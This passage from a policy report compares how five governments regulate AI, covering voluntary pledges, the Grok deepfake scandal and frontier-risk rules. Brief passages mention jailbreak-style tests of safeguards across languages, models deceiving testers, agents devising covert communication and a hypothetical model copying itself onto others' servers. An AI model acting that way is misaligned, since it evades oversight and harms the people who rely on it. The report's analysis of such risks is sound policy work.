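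One pattern supports the investment explanation. Singapore and the UAE, which depend most on foreign companies choosing to locate there, are the only two of the five that have not moved towards a general AI law for companies. But those two governments also face less pressure from voters and opposition parties, and five countries are too few to separate the two explanations.

### Does regulation drive investment away?

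Governments could be wrong to think that soft rules attract investment. AI laws are so new that hardly any research measures their effect on investment, but economists have studied the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018.

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, used venture capital deals from July 2017 to September 2018 to measure how the gap between the EU and the United States changed once the law applied. This method removes trends common to both. They found that, relative to the United States, the EU had 17.6% fewer weekly deals and 39.6% less money in the average deal.

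Their method can overstate the loss if investors moved money from Europe to America. In an invented example, European deals fall from 100 a week to 90 while American deals rise from 100 to 108. The method puts the law's effect at 18 deals a week, but if investors would otherwise have made the eight extra American deals in Europe, Europe has lost only ten. The data also cover only about four months after the law took effect, when many investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave.

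Other studies found longer-lasting effects. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store after GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps halved. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and Peng, 2024) used records from a large cloud provider and found that EU firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than comparable American firms.

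The closest evidence on AI comes from an experiment in which Cuéllar, Larsen, Lee and Webb (2022) gave information about possible AI regulations to randomly chosen groups among more than a thousand American managers. Managers who received it attached more importance to safety, privacy and bias, but were less inclined to adopt AI. They also shifted planned spending from training staff and buying software towards developing a strategy. These were stated intentions, which managers may not follow.

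Together, the studies give a government reason to fear that a broad law will deter some investment. They apply most directly to Brazil's bill, which, like the GDPR, would cover ordinary businesses in every sector. But some of the lost activity may have been harmful, such as apps that collected data their users would have refused to share, and the figures don't measure what people gained from better privacy.

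They are much less informative about Japan's amendment, which would apply to a few very large providers. Evidence about venture deals and phone apps is also a poor guide to data centres, whose owners care mainly about electricity, land, chips and tax.

What triggers a duty can also affect where developers build. Suppose Orrin, the invented chatbot developer, rents chips in Osaka and sells its chatbot in Japan. Under the Japanese outline, Orrin's duties depend on how much people use the service in Japan, so it couldn't escape them by renting chips elsewhere. Brazil's copyright payments could depend in practice on where Orrin trains, which would give it a reason to train outside Brazil. A government that wants both investment and binding rules would do better to base duties on where a service is sold than on where it is trained.

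### Other explanations

Legal tradition explains little by itself. Japan and Brazil both have civil codes in the continental European tradition, yet Brazil's Senate passed a binding bill within six months of Japan's government hearing its study group's doubts about one. India and Singapore share English common law but have diverged since July 2026. Narrower legal habits matter more. Japan's long use of administrative guidance made a statute without penalties seem workable, while Brazil could build on a constitution with many enforceable rights and a recent data protection law. But such habits change slowly, so they can't explain why a government would change its position within a year.

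A shortage of regulatory staff is a good reason for caution in India, whose IT ministry had nobody to judge a developer's tests in 2024. But Singapore probably has the most capable regulators of the five and still prefers guidance, while Brazil's Senate voted to give the lead role to a small, young data protection authority. Staffing affects the form of a law more than whether a government wants one. A few officials could supervise the handful of companies that Japan's amendment would cover, but they could not inspect every lender in Brazil.

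Legislative politics largely explains the outcome in Brazil, where a binding bill passed one house and has stalled in the other amid lobbying, a copyright dispute and an election. It partly fits Japan. The ruling coalition lacked a lower-house majority when the Diet passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025 (the prime minister's party won a large one in February 2026), so a bill without penalties was a safe choice. But penalties for a few foreign AI companies would hardly have been unpopular in 2025. The UAE is the clearest counterexample, since its government can legislate by decree and still has no AI law for companies.

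### Pressure from Washington

The US government has opposed foreign rules that burden American technology companies. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and chip export limits on countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory. India had already abolished its 6% tax on foreign companies' online advertising that April, during trade talks with Washington. At the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026, the American delegation rejected global governance of AI, as a BBC journalist pointed out to Vaishnaw.

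Brazil has faced the most direct pressure. On 9 July 2025 Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods, citing the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro and Brazilian court orders against American social media companies. On 15 July the US Trade Representative opened an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the United States to retaliate against foreign practices it finds unreasonable or discriminatory. The investigation covered digital trade, Brazil's instant payment system Pix, ethanol, intellectual property, corruption and illegal deforestation. The digital complaints included liability for what users post and limits on sending personal data abroad.

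Trump exempted coffee, beef and some other foods that November. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law he had used did not authorise tariffs, so the Section 301 investigation became the firmer legal basis for any new tariffs. The Trade Representative had twelve months, until July 2026, to reach a finding. By then the Chamber's leaders had postponed the AI vote until after the October election.

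The timing partly supports the idea that deputies feared retaliation, but Congress passed other digital laws under the same threat. In August 2025, about six weeks after the investigation opened, it approved binding duties to protect children online. In December 2026, the Chamber voted against self-preferencing by large platforms, a measure aimed more directly at American companies than the AI bill is. Fear of US retaliation may have made delay more attractive to deputies who already wanted it, but it probably explains no more than that.

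American pressure alone also does not easily explain Japan's choices. Japan depends on the United States for its defence, yet its binding competition law on smartphone software, aimed at Apple and Google, took full effect in December 2025. The AI amendment would mainly affect American companies too.

### Why the 2026 changes are the hardest test

India's industrial aims stayed the same while its position on law changed, and often the same people spoke for both. The Cabinet approved the chip programme twelve days after Krishnan's July remarks about separate AI legislation. In November, just over two weeks after Vaishnaw's call for a law, Krishnan set a two-year target for developing an Indian GPU, according to IANS's *India targets indigenous GPU development in 2 years to boost semiconductor ambitions* (2026). Vaishnaw still wanted India to be the world's centre for AI applications, as Open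 Magazine's *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* reported.

Japan's aims were just as steady. The government kept its goal of making Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI, and in July it loosened privacy rules to help developers, but by November it was drafting penalties.

If winning investment had been the decisive reason for soft rules, Japan and India should have kept them, because that aim did not change. Japanese officials had revised their assessment of what highly capable models could do, and had found that some companies would not answer questions. Indian ministers have explained themselves less fully, but they too pointed to growing risks.

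If both soft and binding rules count as industrial policy, the investment explanation fits either choice and can't predict which one a country will make. Its defenders could argue that binding rules do count, because people use AI more when they trust it. Japan's ruling party has said roughly this, and it may be true.

The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that industrial aims influence who has to bear the duties. The Indian government's economists judged in *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter of the Economic Survey from January 2026, that catching up with the largest models would be prohibitively expensive, and they recommended specialised systems instead. They wanted room for experiments first and binding duties only where risks and imbalances were greatest. A country that doesn't expect to build frontier models loses little by regulating them. Japan's plan fits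 this closely, since it would put duties mainly on foreign providers and apply only guidelines to Japanese companies that use those providers' models.

The fit may not last, because Japan is spending ¥387.3 billion on a robotics model that might one day pass the capability threshold, and Krishnan wants Indian models to compete with the best in the world. If these efforts succeed, both governments will have to apply their rules to companies they have subsidised.

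India's consultation paper and draft law will be a further test of this explanation. The government has backed 20 Indian foundation model projects and offers discounted chips to train them, so it could make safety testing a condition of the subsidy without waiting for parliament. If the draft law exempted Indian developers regardless of what their models could do, that would be strong evidence that industrial policy determined who must follow the rules. A threshold based on capability would be harder to interpret, because it would currently exempt nearly all Indian developers.

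## Do voluntary rules change what companies do?

Governments that relied on voluntary rules, whether to attract investment or to keep the rules up to date, had to assume that companies would follow them. Japanese officials had lost some of that confidence by November 2026, when they reported that unnamed companies had declined to answer an official inquiry. A few refusals are weak evidence of how companies behave in general, but researchers have studied voluntary programmes in older industries for decades, and since 2025 some have scored AI companies on the pledges they signed.

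### Why a company might comply

In *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* (2025), Yoshinaga, a legal scholar at Keio University, argued that Japanese companies follow guidelines because they fear a damaged reputation, the loss of government support, or stricter rules later. Yoshinaga gave no figures on compliance. The paper added that the government might need stronger measures if soft law failed, and a year later Japan was drafting such measures.

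Fear of a stricter law makes a company follow a voluntary code only if doing so lowers the chance of that law enough to justify the expense. Suppose that a voluntary code asks Orrin, the invented chatbot developer, to run safety tests that cost $2 million a year, and that a binding law would cost it $30 million. If Orrin is one of five developers that politicians watch closely, running the tests might lower the chance of a law by ten percentage points. That is worth $3 million to Orrin, so it runs them. If Orrin is one of 200 developers, running the tests might lower the chance by only half a point, which is worth $150,000, so it skips them and hopes that the others comply. The threat also disappears if ministers have convinced everyone that they will never legislate, as some of these governments came close to doing in 2024 and 2025.

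A company free-rides when it skips the tests a code requires but still benefits from the code's reputation. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) points out that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, which weakens each company's reason to prevent the failure. If nobody checks compliance, companies with poor records may be the most eager to join because they have the most to hide (adverse selection), and companies that have joined may adopt the rules on paper but do little to follow them (moral hazard).

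Voluntary codes can also influence companies without threats. When members meet, they can shame laggards, share useful techniques and gradually change what managers consider normal.

### The chemical industry's experience

The classic test of these arguments is King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), which examines Responsible Care, a programme that the American chemical industry's trade association created in 1989. Public opinion of the industry had fallen through the 1980s, partly because of the 1984 disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people.

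Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 practices between them. The codes told companies which procedures to have but did not set targets for results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could choose by how much. Each company assessed its own progress every year and reported it to the association, which had not expelled anyone for falling short.

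American law requires factories to report their toxic emissions, so King and Lenox could measure emissions independently of the programme. They used data on 3,606 sites belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated how much a site would normally emit given its size and branch of the industry. They counted a site as relatively dirty if it emitted more than that, then compared members with non-members.

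Dirtier firms were more likely to join, which is consistent with adverse selection. Members also improved more slowly than non-members, relative to their branch of the industry. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, so they were cautious about claiming that the programme did harm. They were more confident that it had not sped up members' progress.

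After the programme began, non-members improved faster than before, while members kept improving at their old rate. One possible explanation is that the programme drew outsiders' attention to the companies that had stayed out. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so anyone looking only at totals would have concluded that the programme had worked.

The study has weaknesses. Members may have reported their emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier, and the figures don't cover other parts of the codes, such as preparing for accidents. It also covers only one case. King and Lenox compared it with the American nuclear power industry, whose self-regulation the scholar Joseph Rees had judged highly successful. That industry had fewer companies, and they competed less. Most importantly, a public regulator backed the scheme. The industry's institute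 twice passed its findings about a plant to that regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

Responsible Care later became stricter. A defender of the programme, quoted in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), said that by 2002 it had a compulsory security programme with outside checks. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King wrote that a federal government report credited the research with helping to improve Responsible Care. King also thought that effective programmes need impartial checks, as well as pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation.

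Like the original version of Responsible Care, Japan's AI Guidelines for Business and Singapore's frameworks let each company decide how to meet them and do not require outside checks.

### What companies report under the Hiroshima Process

AI has no equivalent of the emissions register, so researchers mostly rely on what companies choose to publish. The broadest collection of these disclosures comes from the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan launched in 2023 as chair of the G7. That December, the process produced an international code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code lists 11 actions, including identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly and marking AI-made content.

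In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, opened a framework for companies to report how they follow the code. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) described the original version as 39 questions in seven sections, which companies could answer at any length. The OECD publishes the reports without verifying the answers, and had published 60 by 30 November 2026.

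| Home country | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026, to 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| India | 1 | 1 |
| Others | 6 | 5 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

Infosys, an IT services company, filed both Indian reports. No organisation from Singapore, Brazil or the UAE has filed one. Most of the Japanese filers are large, established companies such as NTT, Fujitsu, NEC and Hitachi, which have dealt with ministries for decades. Their participation fits Yoshinaga's account of why Japanese firms follow official advice.

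The French figure suggests that this is not unique to Japan. France chaired the G7 in 2026, and the OECD launched a simpler version of the framework in Paris that May. French organisations went from no reports to ten. Companies seem to respond when their own government takes an interest and reporting takes only some paperwork, although the simpler version probably helped too.

At the May launch, OECD (2026) named 55 organisations that had pledged to report under the new version, but only about 20 of them had a 2026 report online by the end of November. Mistral AI, France's best-known model developer, had not published one. Some organisations may still report, since companies can submit at any time.

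Bogen and colleagues examined the first 24 reports, surveyed people who work on AI and interviewed some of them. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Most answers were general and hard to verify, and many companies did not distinguish between measures already in use and measures they were planning. Companies described testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or other results. These problems were partly due to the questions, many of which asked only whether a company did something.

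The answers in OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) vary widely in detail. OpenAI wrote that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, had tried to make GPT-4o misbehave before launch. When asked whether it used incident reports, including those from other organisations, to identify risks, it answered only "yes".

The reports may still do some good inside companies. According to the *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, participants described several internal benefits. Bogen and colleagues also found that writing a report could help a company spot gaps and settle who was responsible for what. But these are volunteers' accounts of their own improvement, and members of Responsible Care could have given similar ones. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped develop the framework had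 filed a report when Bogen and colleagues wrote.

### The Seoul commitments

The pledges made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 were more demanding. Companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, explaining how they would assess severe risks from their most capable models, at what point a risk would become intolerable, and what they would do then. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that point.

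None of the signatories came from India, Japan, Singapore or Brazil, but two came from Abu Dhabi. G42, a company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, published its framework. The government-owned Technology Innovation Institute, which builds the Falcon models, had not done so by early 2026, about a year after the deadline. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists it among six signatories that missed their commitment, along with Mistral AI, Inflection AI and three Chinese companies.

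They also scored the twelve frameworks that companies did publish, giving each one 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm promise scored higher than a phrase like "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

G42 scored 24%, the third-highest score. It did best on governance, meaning who takes decisions and who checks them, scoring 38% against a median of 20%. Stelling and colleagues disclosed that their employer, the non-profit SaferAI, had helped G42 write its framework, so these results call for some caution. The score also covers only the framework's text, not whether G42 follows it.

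Low scores were partly inevitable because the benchmark came from industries with decades of practice. It may be fairer to compare the companies with the best promises any of them had already made. A company that copied the best existing promise on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. All twelve companies scored badly on stating how much risk they would accept, and most used words like "severe" without defining them, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether a company has broken its promise.

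California's SB 53 gives such documents more force by requiring large frontier developers to publish a framework and allowing fines of up to $1 million if they violate it. Because the companies still write much of the rule themselves, the risk of a fine also gives them a reason to make their promises vague.

### Scores for the White House pledges

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including outside testing, protection of model weights (the files needed to copy a model) and marks on AI-made images and audio. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two of the researchers independently scored each company on public documents up to the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the scores and settled the rest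 with their co-authors.

The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI met 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after most of the others, met 13%. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%.

The scores on individual indicators are more informative than the averages. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information about risks with the government. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. Some of them may have good security that they prefer not to describe, and a few companies on the list hardly develop models.

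High scores could mislead too. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-made content, but many of them passed only because they made no audio or image models. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%.

These scores are weaker evidence of cause than King and Lenox's study, which had data on factory emissions from before and after the programme began and compared members with firms that had stayed out. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, at one point in time, so OpenAI might have met 83% of the indicators without signing anything. Wang and colleagues suspected that the early signatories scored higher because their ordinary business practices already fitted the pledges better.

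The AI studies only partly answer whether voluntary rules change what companies do. They show that companies keep only some of their voluntary promises, most readily those that are easy to keep or help sell the product. This is roughly what the theory predicts for rules without sanctions.

### The Grok images

A scandal in the winter of 2025–26 tested several governments at almost the same time. Users of the social network X found that they could post a photo of a real person and have Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, edit it to show that person undressed or in a sexual pose. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* notes that ordinary photos from the internet were enough, and that the targets included celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, gives an estimate of 23,000 or more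 child sexual abuse images, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample.

xAI had signed the Seoul commitments and published a framework, but the framework dealt with catastrophic risks and had little to say about fake nudes. No voluntary AI code stopped xAI from releasing the feature.

The five governments reacted very differently.

| Government | First known public step | Power behind it | Known result |
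|---|---|---|---|
| India | 2 January: letter demanding a review of Grok and a report within 72 hours | Loss of safe harbour under the IT Act | X admitted lapses, blocked about 3,500 items and deleted over 600 accounts |
| Japan | 16 January: minister said officials had asked X for improvements | Official request; no power to order changes to an AI system | X had not replied by that day |
| Brazil | 20 January: joint recommendation from the data protection authority, prosecutors and the consumer agency | Data protection and consumer law | Agencies found X's answer inadequate and issued orders in February |
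| Singapore | Appears to have relied on talks between IMDA, the media regulator, and X | Codes of practice for online services | No public order known |
| UAE | None known | — | — |

India moved fastest, and did so without an AI law. Its IT ministry threatened to remove X's safe harbour, which matters far more to the company than one Grok feature. X asked for more time, but by about 11 January it had told the ministry that it would comply with Indian law. The ministry's legal position was weaker than it suggested in its letter, since it is doubtful whether safe harbour covers pictures generated by a chatbot.

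Japan's request was the kind of step the AI Promotion Act was written for. Kimi Onoda, then the minister responsible for AI, said the government would consider every option, including legal measures, if X did not improve. Her warning was meant to create the credible threat that voluntary rules need, but it came two weeks after India's letter.

Brazil's authorities first recommended changes, then issued orders backed by the threat of fines when X's answer didn't satisfy them. They could do this without the AI bill pending in the Chamber of Deputies because editing a photo of an identifiable person involves personal data, so a general privacy law applied.

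The UAE's silence is harder to interpret. The country has strict laws on indecent material online, and officials may have dealt with X privately. But MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company chaired by the national security adviser, invested in a $20 billion funding round that xAI announced on 6 January, while the images were spreading. The state therefore had a reason to keep quiet and, as an investor, a private way to complain.

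### What made xAI change

X limited Grok's image generation on the platform to paying subscribers on 9 January. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. By then India had sent its letter, Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's online safety regulator had opened an investigation. Japan's minister spoke and Brazil issued its recommendation after the main change, so neither public step can have caused it. Nobody outside the company can tell which of the earlier actions mattered most, but all of them came from governments that could block a service, fine it or remove a legal protection.

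The change was also incomplete. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated images still on Grok's platform. According to AsiaOne, two American state attorneys general sued Musk's companies on 23 November, arguing that they had avoided safeguards when they designed and launched the chatbot.

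Binding law did not guarantee a quick result either. The European Commission opened an investigation in January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and in December Vergnolle still regarded the case as a test of whether the EU could enforce its rules. The EU has since added a ban on apps that make such images. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs that extra rule or only needs to enforce the old ones, and the case gives some support to the second view. India got a quicker response by using an old statute than the EU did through a formal investigation, but India asked for removals and promises, while the Commission has to prove a breach.

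The scandal appears to have prompted little new law in the five countries. India's rules on synthetic media followed in February, but the draft came before it. Japan's working group, which began meeting nine months after the scandal, left deepfakes to existing law.

### How far the case bears on frontier risk

The Grok images were unusually easy to regulate once they existed. Anyone with an X account could see and count them, the victims could complain, and many of the images were already illegal. The harm grew with each new image, so a government that acted after a week still prevented much of it. The developer and the platform belonged to the same group, so officials could press xAI by threatening X.

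Suppose instead that Orrin's chatbot gives someone useful help with a biological weapon. The conversation is private, and there is no victim yet to complain. A 72-hour deadline would matter only if somebody told the ministry in time, and removing the content afterwards would not take back the information. Government action after the fact, which worked tolerably well in January, would come too late. Governments would have to depend on what the developer did before release, where the scored frameworks were weak.

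The case is better evidence of how one signatory behaves. A company that releases an image editor without blocking obvious abuse may also be careless about less visible dangers, though the two kinds of safety work differ and different teams often do them.

Stelling and colleagues give more direct evidence. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. xAI's draft framework had also set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattack skills. The final framework, published in August, no longer included the thresholds. None of the five governments is known to have written to xAI about this.

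## Did any of these regimes cover frontier risk?

When xAI dropped its thresholds in August 2025, none of the five governments had a binding rule it could have cited to the company. None has one in December 2026 either, although Japan is drafting one and Brazil's stalled bill contains something close. Yet all five had joined the Bletchley Declaration at the first international AI safety summit, held in Britain in November 2023, and so agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

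### Six questions for each government

Six questions help compare what the governments did next. Do their rules single out the most capable models? Do they name loss of control, or misuse that could cause mass harm? Must developers test a model before release, and must they report serious incidents? Can a public body test the model itself? Can anyone order a halt?

In the table, a single answer means nothing changed between the end of 2025 and December 2026. If something changed, an arrow separates the earlier answer from the later one. "Draft" refers to Japan's planned amendment and Brazil's bill, neither of which is law.

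| Question | Japan | India | Singapore | UAE | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singles out the most capable models | Soft law → soft law and draft | No | No | No | Draft |
| Names mass-harm misuse or loss of control | Soft law → soft law and draft | Soft law | Only in a research agenda | No | Draft, by implication |
| Requires testing before release | No → draft, indirectly | No | No | No | Draft |
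| Requires developers to report incidents | No → draft | Only attacks on their own systems | No | No | Draft |
| Public body can test the model | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement | Only as owner | Audits for bias |
| Someone can order a halt | No → draft | Can block access | Can block access | Can block access; can instruct firms the state controls | Can block access or suspend data use; draft goes further |

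Several of these answers are open to dispute. Japan's entries for 2025 rest on the AI Guidelines for Business, which already had a part for companies that handle advanced AI systems. Under that part, which is based on the G7's Hiroshima principles, developers should look for dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. The entries may still look generous, since the AI Promotion Act treats a frontier model like any other AI system. The planned amendment would make some of the guidelines binding. It is less certain that it would require testing, because the drafters wrote of "safety measures" without naming tests, so a provider could argue that watching its service closely after launch was enough.

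India's committee wrote at some length about these dangers in the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which sort AI's risks into six groups: malicious uses, bias, transparency failures, systemic risks, loss of control and national security. The committee said that loss of control "could disrupt public order and safety". Under national security it listed cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and elsewhere it considered AI agents that invent covert ways to communicate with each other. Its examples do not include help with chemical or biological weapons. It used "systemic risks" to mean market concentration, geopolitical instability and changes in regulation, whereas the EU uses the term for dangers from the largest models.

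The committee's remedies were much narrower than its list. It recommended that people review critical decisions to guard against loss of control. For high-speed trading, where nobody could keep up, it suggested circuit breakers that stop a system automatically. These precautions are sensible for a bank, but they would do little if Orrin, the invented chatbot developer, trained a model that could copy itself onto another company's servers, because the danger would begin at Orrin.

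Since 2022, India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, has required companies to report many kinds of cyber incident, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours. If someone stole Orrin's model from a server in Mumbai, Orrin would have to report the theft. But if a criminal used Orrin's chatbot to attack a hospital, the hospital, not Orrin, would have to report the attack.

### Brazil's clauses on general-purpose models

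At the end of 2025, Brazil's bill was the only binding text, in force or proposed, that set duties for powerful general-purpose models in any of the five countries. The Senate's version requires the developer of a general-purpose or generative system to assess whether the system poses systemic risk. Before selling a system that does, the developer must describe the model, document the tests and analyses used to find and manage foreseeable risks, record the risks it could not remove, and publish a summary of the training data.

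A developer can't document tests it never ran, so this amounts to a testing requirement. But the senators didn't specify which tests to run, or what result would be bad enough to stop a release.

The definition of systemic risk is also loose. According to Zanatta and Rielli, it covers "potential significant adverse effects caused by general-purpose or generative AI systems" on fundamental rights. The senators were thinking mainly of rights such as equality and privacy, and the definition does not mention weapons or loss of control. But Brazil's constitution protects the right to life, so a court could easily apply the definition to a model that helps someone start an epidemic. This is why the table entry is "by implication".

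A late change and an exemption narrow the clauses further. Days before the vote, the Senate committee deleted a requirement that developers of all generative systems identify and reduce foreseeable risks before commercial release. The bill also exempts work done before a system reaches the market. This protects university laboratories and is reasonable for small models, but it leaves out some of the most dangerous months of a frontier model's development. If thieves stole Orrin's strongest model from an office in São Paulo before launch, most of the bill's duties would not yet apply.

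### Singapore, the UAE and the power to block

Singapore's entries are easier to justify. MDDI addressed its 2026 framework for AI agents to organisations that deploy them, and gave "unauthorised or erroneous actions" as an example of the new risks. Its advice to these organisations is the same however capable the agent's underlying model is.

The safety wording in the UAE's AI charter refers only to systems that "pose risks", which is too vague to count as naming mass harm. The national AI security policy comes closer because it covers protecting models from theft. The most specific Emirati text on frontier risk is the safety framework of the company G42, which names biological threats and offensive cyber abilities and sets out when G42 would add safeguards against them.

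The row on halts needs the most explanation because Japan, which started with the least power to stop an AI service, was the first of the five to draft a targeted power to do so. Its constitution protects the secrecy of communications, and its officials have no general power to block websites. India's government can order internet providers to block an online service on grounds such as national security, as it did with TikTok in 2020. Singapore and the UAE can also block services, and Brazil's Supreme Court shut off X for more than a month in 2024. Japan's going first may be partly a coincidence, but a minister who can already cut off a chatbot has less reason to ask for a new law.

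Blocking is a poor substitute for an order to the developer. Determined users can get around a block, people who have already downloaded a model can keep using it, and blocking cannot affect a model still in training.

### What the safety institutes can do

Japan, Singapore and India each have an AI safety institute, a public body that tests AI models and develops methods for testing them, but none can require a company to hand over a model.

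Japan set up its institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency that works on computer security and digital skills. The institute has no statute of its own giving it powers over companies. In September 2024 it published guides on what to evaluate in an AI system and on red teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. In October 2025 it signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic, so its access to that company's models depends on Anthropic's consent.

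The institute had around 30 staff in 2025, and in December of that year the government said it wanted about 200, roughly as many as Britain's has. Funding will have to grow too. If each specialist cost ¥10 million a year, 200 would cost ¥2 billion, almost twice the draft fiscal 2026 budget for all AI governance.

In May 2024, Singapore made an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, its AI safety institute. The centre is well placed to develop testing methods, but as part of a university it has no legal power over developers. It works closely with IMDA, which has legal powers over telecoms and media companies.

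Singapore's best-known contribution is a joint test of AI safeguards in different languages, which its institute led and which published its results in June 2025. Institutes and government bodies from Japan, Britain, Kenya and several other places took part. They translated thousands of prompts into ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili, and gave them to two models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. Some prompts asked for help with crimes or for private information, and others used tricks to get past the safeguards. The testers found that the safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English. They could not rely on a language model alone to grade the answers, so people had to check them.

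This work is useful because it addresses a problem that American developers have little reason to study first. But it has little to do with frontier risk, because neither model was at the frontier and the testers looked at ordinary harmful requests. A later joint exercise covered AI agents, with Britain's institute leading the part on cyberattacks. None of the three Asian institutes is known to have published its own test of whether a frontier model could help with a major cyberattack or a biological weapon.

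India announced its institute in January 2025 as a network of universities and other partners under the IndiaAI Mission. The committee that wrote India's Guidelines wanted it to work on tests and standards and to issue guidance on how existing laws apply to AI. Krishnan, the IT ministry's senior civil servant, called the institute's expertise "critical" in his foreword. The Mission has funded academic projects on subjects such as bias and how to detect deepfakes, the harms Indian ministers talk about most. India's institute also has no statutory basis, and no public figure for its full-time staff is known.

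### The Singapore Consensus and the New Delhi commitments

Singapore's government has gone further on frontier risk in research than in its advice to companies. In April 2025 it hosted a conference of more than 100 researchers from 11 countries, including the United States and China, and in May the participants published the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The paper sorts the open problems into development, assessment and control. Development covers how to build a system that does what its makers intend. Assessment covers how to measure dangers, including a model's ability to help with attacks or to escape control. Control covers how to monitor a system after release and step in when it misbehaves.

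The participants also looked for research that rivals could safely share. Competing companies or states may both gain from a better method of detecting that a model is deceiving its testers, because the method doesn't make either side's models stronger. That was a practical basis for cooperation three months after the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement of the Paris AI summit.

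The Consensus is a research agenda, so it calls only for funding and attention from governments and developers. Singapore did not turn it into advice for companies. MDDI's framework for AI agents, published eight months later, dealt with payments and customer databases.

India had a similar opportunity when it hosted the next summit in February 2026. Vaishnaw, the IT minister, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, which leading foreign developers and Indian companies such as Sarvam accepted voluntarily. Under the first of the two commitments, companies would publish anonymised, aggregated information on how people use AI, to help governments make policy on jobs and skills. Under the second, they would strengthen evaluations in more languages and cultural settings, particularly for the Global South.

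The commitments do not cover frontier risk. The signatories did not promise to look for dangerous abilities, set a limit on risk or hold back a model, all of which companies had promised in Seoul less than two years earlier. The word "frontier" in the title describes the companies. The second commitment touches on safety indirectly. The joint test had found weaker safeguards outside English, and a company that evaluates its model in Telugu may notice that the model gives advice it refuses to give in English, depending on what the company chooses to test.

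India's choice had a reasonable basis. The Seoul pledges offered very little to a farmer who speaks only Bhojpuri, and officials who must plan for millions of young job-seekers have good reason to want data on how AI is changing work. But India could have asked companies to meet these needs in addition to the Seoul pledges, and reviewed at its own summit whether they had kept those pledges.

### After Claude Mythos

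On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access only to a limited group of companies and organisations, so that they could repair the flaws before attackers had similar tools.

Six days before the announcement, Prime Minister Takaichi and President Macron had already agreed to deepen cooperation on safety and security risks from AI models (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026). After the announcement, officials in Asia at first focused mostly on defence. Finance ministers in Japan and India met bankers that month to discuss the threat, and Singapore's cybersecurity agency urged organisations to prepare. In June, the Japanese government released a draft revision of its AI plan, prepared with Mythos in mind. The draft also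 included support for tools that detect AI-generated content, Japan Herald reported, so officials were still handling the new danger together with older ones.

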